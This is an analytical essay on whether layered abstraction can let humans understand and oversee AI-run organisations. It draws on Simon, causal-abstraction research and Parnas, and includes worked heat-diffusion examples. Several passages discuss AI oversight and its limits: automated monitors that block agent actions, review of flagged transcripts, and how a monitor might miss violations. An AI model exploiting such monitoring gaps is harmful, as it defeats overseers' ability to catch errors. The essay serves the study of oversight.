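# Hierarchical abstraction as a way for humans to understand very complex systems

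## The claim that layers let people understand systems too large for one mind

Hierarchical abstraction describes a large system in layers, so that a person near the top works with a few broad parts and looks inside one only when its detail matters. Managers use it to run companies, engineers to design chips and software, and governments to follow an economy through figures such as output and employment. Some researchers hope it will let people still understand companies, codebases and markets once AI systems do most of the detailed work inside them.

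In April 2026, one engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, oversaw Claude while it made more than 800 fixes to the company's software, cutting one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) adds that people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar material in their heads at once. Someone in that position has to rely on something shorter than the code, such as an error count or a list of changes. Leaders have long been in a similar position. Adomaitis, an AI researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, observes that a leader cannot read every email in an organisation and still makes decisions from patterns, signals and experience.

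An abstraction is a description that deliberately leaves out detail so that a person can reason about a system with fewer elements. A monthly budget, for example, is an abstraction of several thousand payments. When abstractions of one system are stacked, each is called a level, and higher levels have fewer and coarser elements. A module is a part of a system whose elements interact mostly with each other, like a payroll department or the section of a program that handles logins. Its interface is the limited set of inputs, outputs and guarantees that others rely on to use it without knowing how it works inside. An employee can send payroll a timesheet and receive a salary without knowing which tax tables the department used.

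Much of this way of thinking goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) defined a hierarchic system as one made of interrelated subsystems, each with subsystems of its own, down to whatever level the observer chooses to treat as elementary. This definition doesn't require one part to have authority over another, so a book with chapters, sections and paragraphs is a hierarchy. The span is the number of parts that one group contains at the next level down, by analogy with the number of subordinates who report to one boss. Simon called a diamond a flat hierarchy because it has a huge span, with an indefinite number of atoms in one crystal and no grouping in between.

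An AI-run system is an organization, codebase, market or infrastructure in which AI systems do most of the detailed work. An overseer is a person responsible for judging and correcting such a system from a high level.

### The argument and the evidence it needs

The case for relying on layers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People already oversee systems that none of them knows in detail.
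2. They manage this by means of layers.
3. People can divide AI-run systems into layers as well as they divide present systems, or better.
4. So people could oversee AI-run systems too.

Showing that people oversee enormous systems, and are not merely in charge of them, requires cases in which the person at the top noticed a failure and corrected it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, cite research which found that company boards cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight all at once. Simon also wrote that if important systems exist that are complex without being hierarchic, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. He left open how far people understand the world because it is hierarchic, and how far it only looks hierarchic because they miss the rest. A list of well-understood layered systems is therefore weak evidence for the claim, since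 the systems that nobody could understand may be missing from it.

Layered organizations may owe much of their success to the people in them rather than to the layers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on human labour and thought at every level. Officials use discretion when they apply a rule, and soldiers can refuse an order. A company could keep the same chart of departments after AI systems replaced its staff, but nobody in accounts would be left to query a strange invoice. If this explanation is right, past success with layers is poor evidence about AI-run systems. To settle the question, researchers would need cases in which an organization kept its structure after the people were removed.

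The claim that AI-run systems will divide into layers at least as well as human-run ones has to be tested on AI-run systems, by checking whether most interactions stay inside the parts (a property Simon called near-decomposability) and whether the descriptions of the parts are accurate. There is some reason for hope, because AI agents can leave a written record of each step, and a company can require them to keep to a prescribed structure without having to win over a reluctant department. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, judging quality partly by whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it. These are opinions about their own company's product, and Anthropic notes that its staff do not fully agree. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've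 been up to anymore".

### Four meanings of "understanding"

According to Manheim and Homewood, an overseer generally needs to know a system's inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. They treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement. A person can have some of these abilities and lack others, so it helps to separate four: predicting what the system will do, choosing an intervention that has the intended effect, finding the cause of a fault, and judging whether the system serves its purpose.

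An ordinary driver can predict that the car will speed up if she presses the pedal, and she can intervene by braking. If the engine dies, she calls a mechanic because she cannot find the cause. Whether the car is taking her where she wants to go is a separate question, which she could not answer with mechanical knowledge alone.

In AI-run work, too, a person can intervene well in a system without finding the cause of a problem themselves. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the affected machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix.

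People can succeed at every other part of understanding a system and still fail to judge its purpose. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy with rapid growth and technical progress where more and more activity serves ends unrelated to people. An official could forecast next year's growth exactly and still miss this problem. Prediction is also limited at this scale. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written by two of the most prominent optimists about human control, acknowledges that the social effects of powerful technologies emerge from complex interactions with people and tend not to be predictable from the technology alone.

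Anyone who claims that layers provide understanding has to specify whether they mean the ability to forecast a system's behavior, find its faults, or judge its purpose. A few aggregate figures may be enough for a forecast. Finding a fault requires a way to trace it down through the levels, and judging purpose requires a standard from outside the system's own measures.

### Cheap to navigate, expensive to verify

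Simon told a story about a watchmaker who built watches of 1,000 parts. He put ten parts together into a stable unit, ten units into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch, so each watch required 111 assemblies (100, then 10, then 1). Simon used the story to explain why layered things are quicker to build when interruptions are common. The same counting shows how much work it takes to read a layered system.

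Suppose a system's parts are sorted into groups of ten, those groups into larger groups of ten, and so on for six levels. The system then has a million parts and 111,111 groups. To trace one fault, an overseer reads descriptions of the top group's ten members, opens the member that seems to contain the fault, and repeats this down to the parts, reading 60 descriptions in all. Checking every group would mean reading about 1.1 million.

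| Parts | Levels of groups | Groups | Items read to trace one fault | Items read to check every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 111 | 30 | 1,110 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 111,111 | 60 | 1,111,110 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 9 | 111,111,111 | 90 | 1,111,111,110 |

A system with a span of *s* and *d* levels has *s*^*d* parts. A trace covers *s* × *d* items, and a full check covers *s*(*s*^*d* − 1)/(*s* − 1). With a span of ten, a thousandfold increase in parts adds 30 items to the trace and makes the full check a thousand times longer. At a minute per item, the trace in a million-part system takes an hour and the full check takes a little over nine working years. For a billion parts, the trace takes an hour and a half and the full check takes more than nine thousand working years.

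Layers make a system easier to navigate but not easier to verify, and changing the group size does not alter this much. With groups of 100, three levels hold a million parts. A trace requires looking at 300 items, while a full check still requires about a million. A full check can never involve fewer items than there are parts, because someone has to look at each part once, and the layers add group descriptions that also need checking.

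Even the figure of 60 holds only if someone has already noticed that something is wrong, the fault lies in one part, and each description on the way down points to the right branch. If a group's description makes a broken part look healthy, the overseer follows the wrong branch and wastes the reading.

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to figures the company published in September and Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. A hierarchy with a span of ten can hold that many agents in five levels, but no human staff could read the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from that month (the bottom row of the table). An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate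 system reviews activity afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human.

So people see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts through this channel, and their workload stays small however busy the agents are. It is harder to know whether they see the right 50. The rate of blocking would be low if the agents behaved well, but also if the monitor missed many violations. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to plant known violations or read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026).

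Having AI do the full check helps only partly. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at the company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Exhaustive checking can also slow AI agents down. Adomaitis describes an experiment in which a group of agents worked on a large software product for two weeks. When every intermediate result had to pass a perfect check, the agents got stuck in loops. They made progress only once they could continue with imperfect code and repair it later. This is an informal account of one trial, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

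### Who holds which view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the optimistic position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see many workable forms of control between having a person approve every AI decision and leaving safety decisions entirely to AI. These include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. They argue that requiring a person to approve every decision fails in most settings, because the approver starts agreeing without real scrutiny or a less careful competitor wins. Their model is the factory, where people once did the manual work and now watch the assembly line, check quality and respond to breakdowns. They expect human work to move to "the boundary between AI systems performing different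 tasks", meaning the interfaces. In response to concerns about speed, they say that people already build narrow automated tools for the fast parts of a nuclear reactor's control and keep charge of the whole.

Task decomposition is based on a related hope. Researchers take a judgement that no person could make unaided, split it into smaller questions that a person can answer, perhaps with an AI assistant, and combine the answers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped to develop this idea, but Kulveit and colleagues also cite him when they predict that AI labour will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee".

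Kulveit and colleagues are the main doubters of this claim. They expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give it up. They also suspect that officials may need still more AI to review AI decisions, in which case the quality of the review would be limited by the quality of the reviewing system. Their argument is based on incentives and heavily hedged, and they do not report a measured failure of layered oversight. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

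The optimists also have critics. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes comparisons to the Industrial Revolution, when people moved to mental work as machines took over physical work. It argues that it is unclear where people would go when machines take over mental work too. A commentary from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for only touching on the risks of doing things at unprecedented volume and speed. Their confidence also depends on their stated premise that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI.

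Neither camp expects people to check everything, but they disagree about whether competition will preserve the points where a person can inspect the work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to remove the boundaries and let AI handle larger tasks from end to end, which makes the work harder to understand. They think the resulting errors will hold companies back, and they point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and then closed. That example supports their view, but car crashes happen in public. A misleading internal report can go unnoticed for years, and a company will not lose business over a fault that no customer sees.

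Better understanding would only partly address Kulveit and colleagues' worry, because people could understand an economy perfectly well and still be unable to steer it. But their proposed response begins with measurement, such as tracking AI's share of national output or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These measures are coarse descriptions of very large systems, and they are useful only if they accurately reflect the details of those systems.

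## When a coarse description can stand in for a detailed one

A description of a large system can leave out most of the detail and still be accurate if the missing detail has little effect on what remains. Simon explained one way this happens, in systems he called nearly decomposable, where the interactions between parts are weak but still matter, and the interactions inside each part are much stronger.

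Herbert Simon's example was a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within any one room have almost the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building. Once the temperature is nearly even within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

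According to Simon, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregates, such as the average temperature of the room next door. So someone studying one room for an afternoon can ignore the other rooms, and someone following the whole building for a week can represent each room by its average temperature.

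### Four cubicles in a row

A smaller building, adapted from Simon's, shows how weak the interactions have to be. Room A contains cubicles A1 and A2, and room B contains B1 and B2. The four cubicles stand in a row, so the rooms share only the wall between A2 and B1. Heat flows between neighboring cubicles in proportion to their temperature difference. The rate constant is 1 per hour inside a room and *e* per hour through the shared wall.

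| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | *e* | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | *e* | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The ones form two blocks, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is either *e* or zero. Simon defined near-decomposability by this pattern. Once the elements are grouped, every rate outside the blocks must be smaller than some small number.

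The temperature of A2 changes at a rate of (A1 − A2) + *e*(B1 − A2), and the other cubicles have similar equations. Solving the four equations shows that differences inside a room fade at a rate of at least 2 per hour, whatever the value of *e*. The difference between the rooms fades at a rate of 1 + *e* − √(1 + *e*²).

At *e* = 0.01, the temperature difference between the rooms halves about every 70 hours, while a difference inside a room halves about every 21 minutes, roughly 200 times faster. If the cubicles start at 26 and 14 degrees in room A and at 12 and 8 degrees in room B, then three hours later both cubicles in room A are within a tenth of a degree of 19.9, and both in room B are within a tenth of a degree of 10.1. After ten days the rooms are less than a degree apart. One thermometer per room would have recorded almost everything that happened after the first few hours.

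At *e* = 1, the wall between the rooms insulates no better than a partition between cubicles. The ratio falls to about 3.4, and the temperature difference between the rooms halves in 71 minutes. Heat now crosses the wall while the cubicles on each side still differ widely in temperature. The amount that crosses depends on which cubicle is warm, which can't be determined from a room's average temperature.

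The difference in speed could help an overseer as much as the smaller number of elements does. With *e* = 0.01, a person who reads two thermometers once a day can follow the building, even though the temperatures in its cubicles change by the minute. Simon thought social systems probably work this way too, citing the general belief that executives higher in an organization plan further ahead.

Simon also thought that near-decomposability is common. Departmental boundaries act like the walls of the building, because most employees deal regularly with only a few colleagues. The price of one good depends mostly on the prices of a few others and on aggregates such as the average price level. Simon made an exception for consumers, because consumption is strongly linked to most industries at once. In a thin gas, the molecules hardly affect each other, so a law that ignores their interactions describes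 the gas well, though less well as the gas becomes denser.

### Intervening and summarizing in either order

Overseers also have to act on a system, and a description that forecasts its undisturbed behavior may still be wrong about the effect of an action. A faithful abstraction is a high-level description that predicts the results of a stated set of interventions as the detailed description would. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, examine a test for this that Rubenstein and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. It compares two ways of reaching a high-level forecast:

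1. Intervene in the detailed model, then summarize the outcome.
2. Summarize the intervention, then carry it out in the high-level model.

The high-level model passes if both procedures give the same result for every intervention in the set, that is, if τ(L(*i*)) = H(ω(*i*)). Here L(*i*) is the outcome of intervention *i* in the detailed model, and τ converts it into a high-level outcome. The function ω converts the detailed intervention into a high-level one, and H gives its outcome in the high-level model. When outcomes are uncertain, both sides of the equation are probability distributions.

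The obvious summary of the four cubicles is the average temperature of each room. In the room-level model, each average moves toward the other at a rate of *e*/2 times the difference between them, because the heat that crosses the wall spreads over two cubicles. Suppose the whole building starts at one temperature and the instruction is to warm room A by 10 degrees. This instruction is ambiguous, because a person could warm both cubicles by 10 degrees or only one of them by 20. The table gives the average temperature of room A three hours later, in degrees above the starting temperature.

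| | *e* = 0.01 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Room-level forecast | 9.852 | 5.25 |
| Result of warming both cubicles by 10 | 9.853 | 5.74 |
| Result of warming only A2 by 20 | 9.829 | 5.43 |
| Result of warming only A1 by 20 | 9.877 | 6.04 |

With a good wall, the choice of cubicle makes the forecast wrong by about 0.025 degrees. If someone heats only A2, the cubicle next to the wall, it starts 10 degrees above the room's average. That excess fades at a rate of 2 per hour, so it adds up to 10/2 = 5 degree-hours. Multiplying by *e*/2, or 0.005, gives an extra loss of 0.025 degrees.

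With a poor wall, the forecast is wrong in all three cases. A better rate for the room-level model would not fix this, because the same instruction leads to 5.43 or 6.04 degrees depending on how someone carries it out, and a single forecast cannot match both.

Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing several variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. They also work through a case in which averaging is exact because every low-level cause has the same total influence on the effects. In the building, A1 and A2 influence room B unequally, since only A2 touches the wall. If the four cubicles stood in a square, with A1 sharing an equally good wall with B2, the room averages would obey a room-level equation exactly, even at *e* = 1 and however the heat was distributed. An accurate summary can therefore come from weak interactions between parts or from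 evenly shared ones.

### The set of interventions has to be stated

In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 people vote on a proposition, and the campaign for it can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The high-level model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way, and it records only each group's total and whether the proposition passed. This summary is exact for decisions about advertising. But if someone persuades the third voter to vote yes, it is unclear which high-level intervention this would be, because the model has no individual voters. Beckers and Halpern avoid the problem by allowing interventions only on the advertisements.

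The building has interventions of this kind too. Warming A2 by 20 degrees and cooling A1 by 20 leaves room A's average unchanged, so the room-level forecast is that nothing will change. But room A loses heat to room B, and its average falls by about 0.05 degrees at *e* = 0.01 and by about 2 degrees at *e* = 1. A claim that a high-level description is faithful therefore means little without a list of the interventions it covers.

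Beckers and Halpern think Rubenstein and colleagues' original test is too easy to pass, because a convenient choice of probabilities or a convenient translation of interventions can hide a real difference between two models. In their stricter versions, the rule for summarizing states also determines the rule for translating interventions. The version they expect to be most useful sorts the low-level variables into separate groups and gives each group one high-level variable, as in the room averages example.

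A different remedy is to keep the ambiguity and measure its effect. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) require the modeler to state how people will carry out each high-level intervention. For example, someone could set a room thermometer's reading at noon by lighting a lighter next to it or by taping the needle in place. Another of their examples is total cholesterol, which combines low-density and high-density lipoprotein. If doctors change the total only through a few diets with similar effects on both components, the total may be a good substitute for the two separate figures. If doctors may use any diet, the error can be larger.

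Orders in a company can be ambiguous. A manager told to "cut costs by 10 percent" can cancel travel or stop maintaining the machines, and the budget shows the same saving either way. To judge whether the budget describes the company faithfully, a reader needs to know which of these the managers do.

### Measuring the error

In practice, high-level descriptions are rarely exact, so it is useful to measure their abstraction error, which is the difference between what the high-level and detailed descriptions predict for the same intervention. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) compares more than thirty ways of scoring a high-level explanation on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, several circuits, a small neural network and a processor. It pairs each detailed simulation with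 a high-level explanation that experts already accept, and with broken versions of that explanation that should score poorly on a good metric.

Two of the systems, like Simon's building, involve heat or diffusion. In one, a thousand particles move randomly in a box, and the high-level model is the standard heat equation applied to 50 sections of the box. The broken version sets the equation's rate of diffusion to zero.

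Many of the scores compare only the two models' outputs under normal conditions. Others compare how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs, or what information each model contains. Méloux and colleagues found that none of these scores reliably separated good explanations from bad ones. The scores that worked best come from intervening in both models and comparing the results, as in the test that Beckers and Halpern describe.

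One controlled experiment shows why comparing outputs is not enough to test an explanation. The real system doubles a number *x* to get *m*, then adds 3. The false explanation triples *x* to get *m*, then takes two-thirds of *m* and adds 3. Both give 2*x* + 3 for every input, but if someone sets *m* to 12 by hand, the real system gives 15 and the false explanation predicts 11.

Méloux and colleagues also propose a score, the causal abstraction error, which averages the gap between the two models over many random interventions. It also disturbs any details that the explanation leaves out entirely, to check whether they have no effect. In one experiment, the explanation left out two switches that formed a hidden backup path. The path stayed off in normal operation and came on when exactly one of the switches was on. Versions of the score that didn't disturb the omitted details missed this path,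 as well as a hidden resource that affected the number of prey. The full score detected all six faults that the researchers had planted in these controlled experiments.

In most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to expose a bad explanation. If an explanation is wrong in a fraction *p* of cases, the number of tests needed is proportional to 1/*p*, however large the underlying system is. This is encouraging for overseers of very large systems, but random testing will usually miss rare disasters. A tester needs about 3,000 random trials to have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that appears once in a thousand cases.

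The gas experiments show how a good summary fails outside its range. The detailed model simulated 128 particles, and the high-level model was the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and ignores forces between particles. The error in predicting pressure was about 0.02 at low density, rose steadily as density increased, and reached roughly 1 at densities above 0.45, nine times the starting density. A more refined law, which allows for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, stayed accurate up to higher densities but then failed as well. The ideal gas law doesn't include the density at which it stops working, and Méloux and colleagues found that limit by comparing the law with the simulated particles.

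These results support testing by intervention, but they come from favorable conditions. Méloux and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning score, and they chose the pass marks after seeing how the scores behaved. They also matched the two levels of each system by hand, using systems whose correct explanation they already knew. Only one or two of the ten main systems left out any detail completely (the paper's appendices are inconsistent about one of them), so the evidence for that part of the test comes mostly from small artificial examples. An overseer of an AI-run company would have no accepted explanation and could not freely intervene in the company thousands of times. The score also relies on a map between the levels that is chosen beforehand, and a sufficiently contrived map can pass.

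Some researchers weight a model's errors by how much each outcome matters. Rischel and Weichwald object that this requires detailed knowledge of what the model is for, and that anyone who had that knowledge could judge the model directly by the actions it recommends. They prefer a general measure when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. Overseers, such as a company's managers, are often between these two cases because they know some of the decisions they will face but not all of them.

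### How errors add up across levels

When a hierarchy has several levels, each description summarizes the one below it, and errors can accumulate. People often check a new summary only against the previous one because they can't check it against the full detail. This check is reliable only if small errors at each step guarantee a small error overall.

Rischel and Weichwald show that they do not under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a very common measure of how badly one forecast performs, on average, when events follow another. The divergence has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as a forecast gives a smaller and smaller probability to something that does happen.

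In one example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. A first simplification drops the influence of one air conditioner, and a second drops that of the other. When someone sets both machines to their highest setting, the first step has an error of 0.22 and the second has an error of 0.39. These add up to 0.61, but the error between the original model and the final one is 1.52. The temperature is above the bottom of the scale 39 percent of the time in the original model and hardly ever in the final one. Such temperatures are already fairly uncommon in the middle model, so a model that almost rules them out looks acceptable when compared only with the middle one.

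Rischel and Weichwald show by construction that the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the error in each of the two abstraction steps is arbitrarily small.

They then develop a measure under which the total error never exceeds the sum of the steps' errors. For the two air conditioners, this measure gives 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 for the whole, which is less than the sum of 0.42. Whether a chain of summaries is safe therefore depends partly on how people measure the error at each step.

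Méloux and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own score. With models of a building's cubicles, its rooms and the whole building, there are three ways to forecast the building: run the building-level model, run the room-level model and summarize its result, or run the cubicle-level model and summarize twice. The building-level and cubicle-level forecasts can be no further apart than the sum of their distances from the room-level forecast. Summarizing two results never pushes them further apart, so the room-level error does not grow when it is carried up to the building level. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the two errors.

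This proof needs two assumptions. The first is that distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the proof gives only a weaker limit with an extra term and needs a further restriction on the forecasts.

The other assumption is that the room-level model is tested on the same interventions, in the same proportions, that instructions from the top produce. Suppose testers always warmed both cubicles evenly, but the staff respond to a real instruction by heating only A2. The error the testers measured would then be irrelevant to the total. This assumption may be hard to meet in an organization, where people test a report under ordinary conditions and rely on it during an emergency.

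Suppose both assumptions hold and a system has six steps between the top and the bottom. If the error at each step is 0.02, the total error is at most 0.12. If it is 0.2, the limit is 1.2, which guarantees nothing because total variation can never exceed 1. When there are many levels of description, each step must therefore be very accurate. The same applies to a chain of written reports, where errors are harder to measure.

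### Levels that need nothing from below

In the ideal case, knowing the lower-level details would not improve a high-level forecast. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses computer programs as its model of this. When a program executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the state of particular electrons in the transistors. A programmer can ignore the electrons, and can run the same program on a machine built differently.

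Rosas and colleagues define three senses in which a high level can be self-contained, or closed:

- Informational closure means that the full detailed history gives no better forecast of the high level than the high level's own history does.
- Causal closure means that every difference that matters for the high level's future is visible at the high level. To check this, they sort detailed histories into groups that lead to the same high-level forecasts, and do the same with high-level histories. The level is causally closed if the two sets of groups correspond one to one.
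- Computational closure means that the rules of the high level are a simplified version of the rules of the low level, so that a person could find them by merging states in the detailed model.

The room averages are not informationally closed when the four cubicles are in a row, because knowing which cubicle is warm improves the forecast. They are closed in the square arrangement because both cubicles in a room have the same contact with the room next door.

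Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. This is useful because checking whether extra detail improves a forecast is often easier than intervening in a system. They also prove that informational closure implies computational closure when the high level is a summary of the system's current state.

The reverse does not hold, because a high level can follow simplified rules of its own even when details from the level below would still improve forecasts of its behavior. Computational closure can also break down when the system departs from its usual statistical pattern, while the other two forms are more robust. This difference matters to overseers because they most need an accurate description when conditions are unusual.

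According to Rosas and colleagues, causal closure guarantees that a high-level description predicts the results of interventions only if the detailed description includes the whole system. If the detailed description leaves something out, closure shows only that the high-level description predicts as well as the available data allow. Suppose a company records the messages between its AI agents on one channel but not on another. The high-level description could appear closed in the records even though messages on the unrecorded channel changed the outcome.

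To be useful, a closed description must also include what the overseer cares about. The average temperature of Simon's sealed building never changes, so its history predicts it perfectly, but it doesn't help someone find out which room is cold. Rosas and colleagues point out that even pure random noise is closed.

### How rare these systems are

Simon acknowledged that "vanishingly few" of all imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, and that requiring a closer approximation leaves even fewer. Counting the possible interactions shows why. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts. Dividing the parts into groups of ten puts only 4,500 of those pairs inside a group. In the other 495,000 pairs, or 99 percent, the two parts are in different groups, so their interactions all have to be weak or absent.

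Weak interactions can also add up. Suppose each part has a link of strength 1 to each of the nine others in its group and a link of strength 0.01 to each of the 990 parts outside it. The inside links have a total strength of 9 and the outside links 9.9, so the outside links together matter more, even though each is a hundred times weaker. Checking that each connection between groups is weak is therefore not enough in a large system.

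Simon gave the example of a grid of 64 letters that he could describe with 35 symbols, because the same small blocks appeared again and again. But some systems have no shorter description. If no part of a structure can be inferred from any other part, any shorter description of it loses something.

Simon nevertheless thought that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are much rarer. He explained this with the idea behind his watchmaker story, that complex things form much faster out of stable smaller units. This is a reason to expect layers in cells and in institutions that grew by combining smaller ones, but there is less reason to expect them in a system that an AI designs all at once.

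Simon warned that people may overlook complex systems that have no hierarchy, because understanding such a system would require working out the interactions of all its elements, which is more than people can remember or calculate. If so, the record of success with layers is also biased.

His remarks on drawing suggest how people could miss connections even when they look carefully. Someone who draws a face usually starts with the outline, adds the eyes and mouth, then fills in details such as the eyelids. People organize other information in the same way. An outline can show relations between the main parts and relations within each part, but not relations between a detail of one part and a detail of another, so that information tends to be lost. A person who describes a company department by department may therefore find few connections between the details of different departments, partly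 because the description had no place for them.

Researchers can reduce this bias by measuring the interactions before deciding where the parts are. Simon suggested finding the groups in a society by recording who talks to whom and looking for clusters. If the agents in an AI-run company keep complete logs, researchers could do the same there and check whether the clusters match the company's official structure. Counting messages could still mislead them, because one rare message can matter more than a thousand routine ones. They would also need tests that intervene in the system.

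A system can have layers even if a search fails to find them. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor. Engineers had built the processor in modules and levels, and Jonas and Kording could observe everything in it, but the methods did not recover a meaningful high-level description of how it worked.

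## Interfaces in software and chips, and the details that leak through them

The engineers who designed that microprocessor already knew its levels because they had created them. People have used layers most deliberately in software and chips. How well the layers work depends on which details each interface hides and whether people can rely on it to behave as specified.

### Which details to hide

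Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program produces an index in which a reader can look up a line of text by any of its words. It moves the first word of a line to the end, repeats this until every word has come first, and lists the resulting lines in alphabetical order. The line "Red brick house" would also appear as "Brick house red" and "House red brick".

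One design gives each step its own module. These modules read the text, shift the words, alphabetize the lines and print the result, and a master module runs them in turn. Based on small experiments, Parnas thought most programmers would choose roughly this design. The modules share tables in the computer's memory, so anyone writing a module has to know the tables' exact layout.

In the other design, each module hides one decision from the others, a principle Parnas called information hiding. A storage module holds the text. Other modules can use it to get the fourth character of the second word in line 12 without depending on where or in what form the text is stored.

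Parnas then listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change, and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Design by processing step | Design by information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input module | Input module |
| Keeping all the text in memory | Every module | Storage module |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Storage module |
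| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | Shifting, alphabetizing and output modules | Shifting module |
| Alphabetizing everything at once | At least the alphabetizing and output modules | Alphabetizing module |

The computer could assemble both designs into exactly the same program. They differ only in the versions that people read, change and divide among themselves. To understand the output module in the step-by-step design, a programmer also has to learn something about input, shifting and alphabetizing. Parnas believed that information hiding avoids this, but he called that a subjective judgment, and a good programmer could write his example program in a week or two.

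Information hiding also slows a program down, because the modules call each other constantly, unless a tool merges them during assembly. After merging, the boundaries between them may no longer be visible in the running code. Parnas also found a mistake in his own interface. It specified the order in which the shifting module lists its lines, which no other module needed to know, and this ruled out a version that produces the lines in alphabetical order from the start.

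Designers choose what a module should hide by predicting what will change, and they can be wrong. If readers of the index want a page number next to each line, even the better design needs changes in three places, because none of its modules hides the decision about what a line consists of. The input module must read the number, the storage module must keep it, and the output module must print it.

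Parnas warned that people easily confuse the benefits of dividing a system well with those of a hierarchy, and noted that the systems that programmers complained about most were often highly modularized. Counting the modules or levels in an AI-run codebase is therefore a poor way to judge whether people can understand it. A better test, which Parnas used, is to list likely changes and count how many modules each would affect.

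### One addition, from program to transistor

A contract is the promise that if an interface's inputs meet certain conditions, its outputs will meet others. Suppose a shop's software contains the line `total = price + tax`. The table shows this addition at each level from the software down to the silicon.

| Level | Promise to the level above | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The total will equal price plus tax, if the result fits in the space set aside for it | Test programs for the compiler, which translates the line into instructions; for a few compilers, a mathematical proof |
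| Instruction set | An "add" instruction will put the sum of two stored numbers in a specified place | Large numbers of test programs, with a reference model for comparison |
| Circuit blocks | An adder will deliver the correct sum before the next tick of the processor's clock | Simulation, proof and timing analysis |
| Gates | A gate will combine its input bits correctly, if their voltages stay within set ranges | Circuit simulation, and test signals for every finished chip |
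| Transistors | A transistor will conduct when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold | Measurements on test structures on the silicon wafer |

Testing alone could not establish that the adder always works. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2^64 different pairs, and at a billion pairs per second an exhaustive test would take about 585 years. But a simple 32-bit adder is a chain of 32 identical circuits, one for each binary digit. Each circuit takes one digit from each number and a carry from its neighbor, and it produces one digit of the sum and a new carry. Its contract is:

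2 × (carry out) + (sum digit) = (first digit) + (second digit) + (carry in)

There are only eight combinations of inputs, so a person can check them all by hand. We can extend this check from one circuit to the whole chain by numbering the digits from zero, multiplying the equation for digit *i* by 2^*i*, and adding all 32 equations. Every carry between neighbors then appears once on each side and cancels, leaving the correct sum of the two numbers, with one final carry if the result needs a 33rd digit.

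Eight checks and a little algebra replace 585 years of testing. This is an exception to the earlier point that layers do not make a system easier to verify, and it holds because all 32 circuits are copies of one design. Checking that design once is enough, although each manufactured chip still needs a test for defects. A company with 32 different departments would not save work this way.

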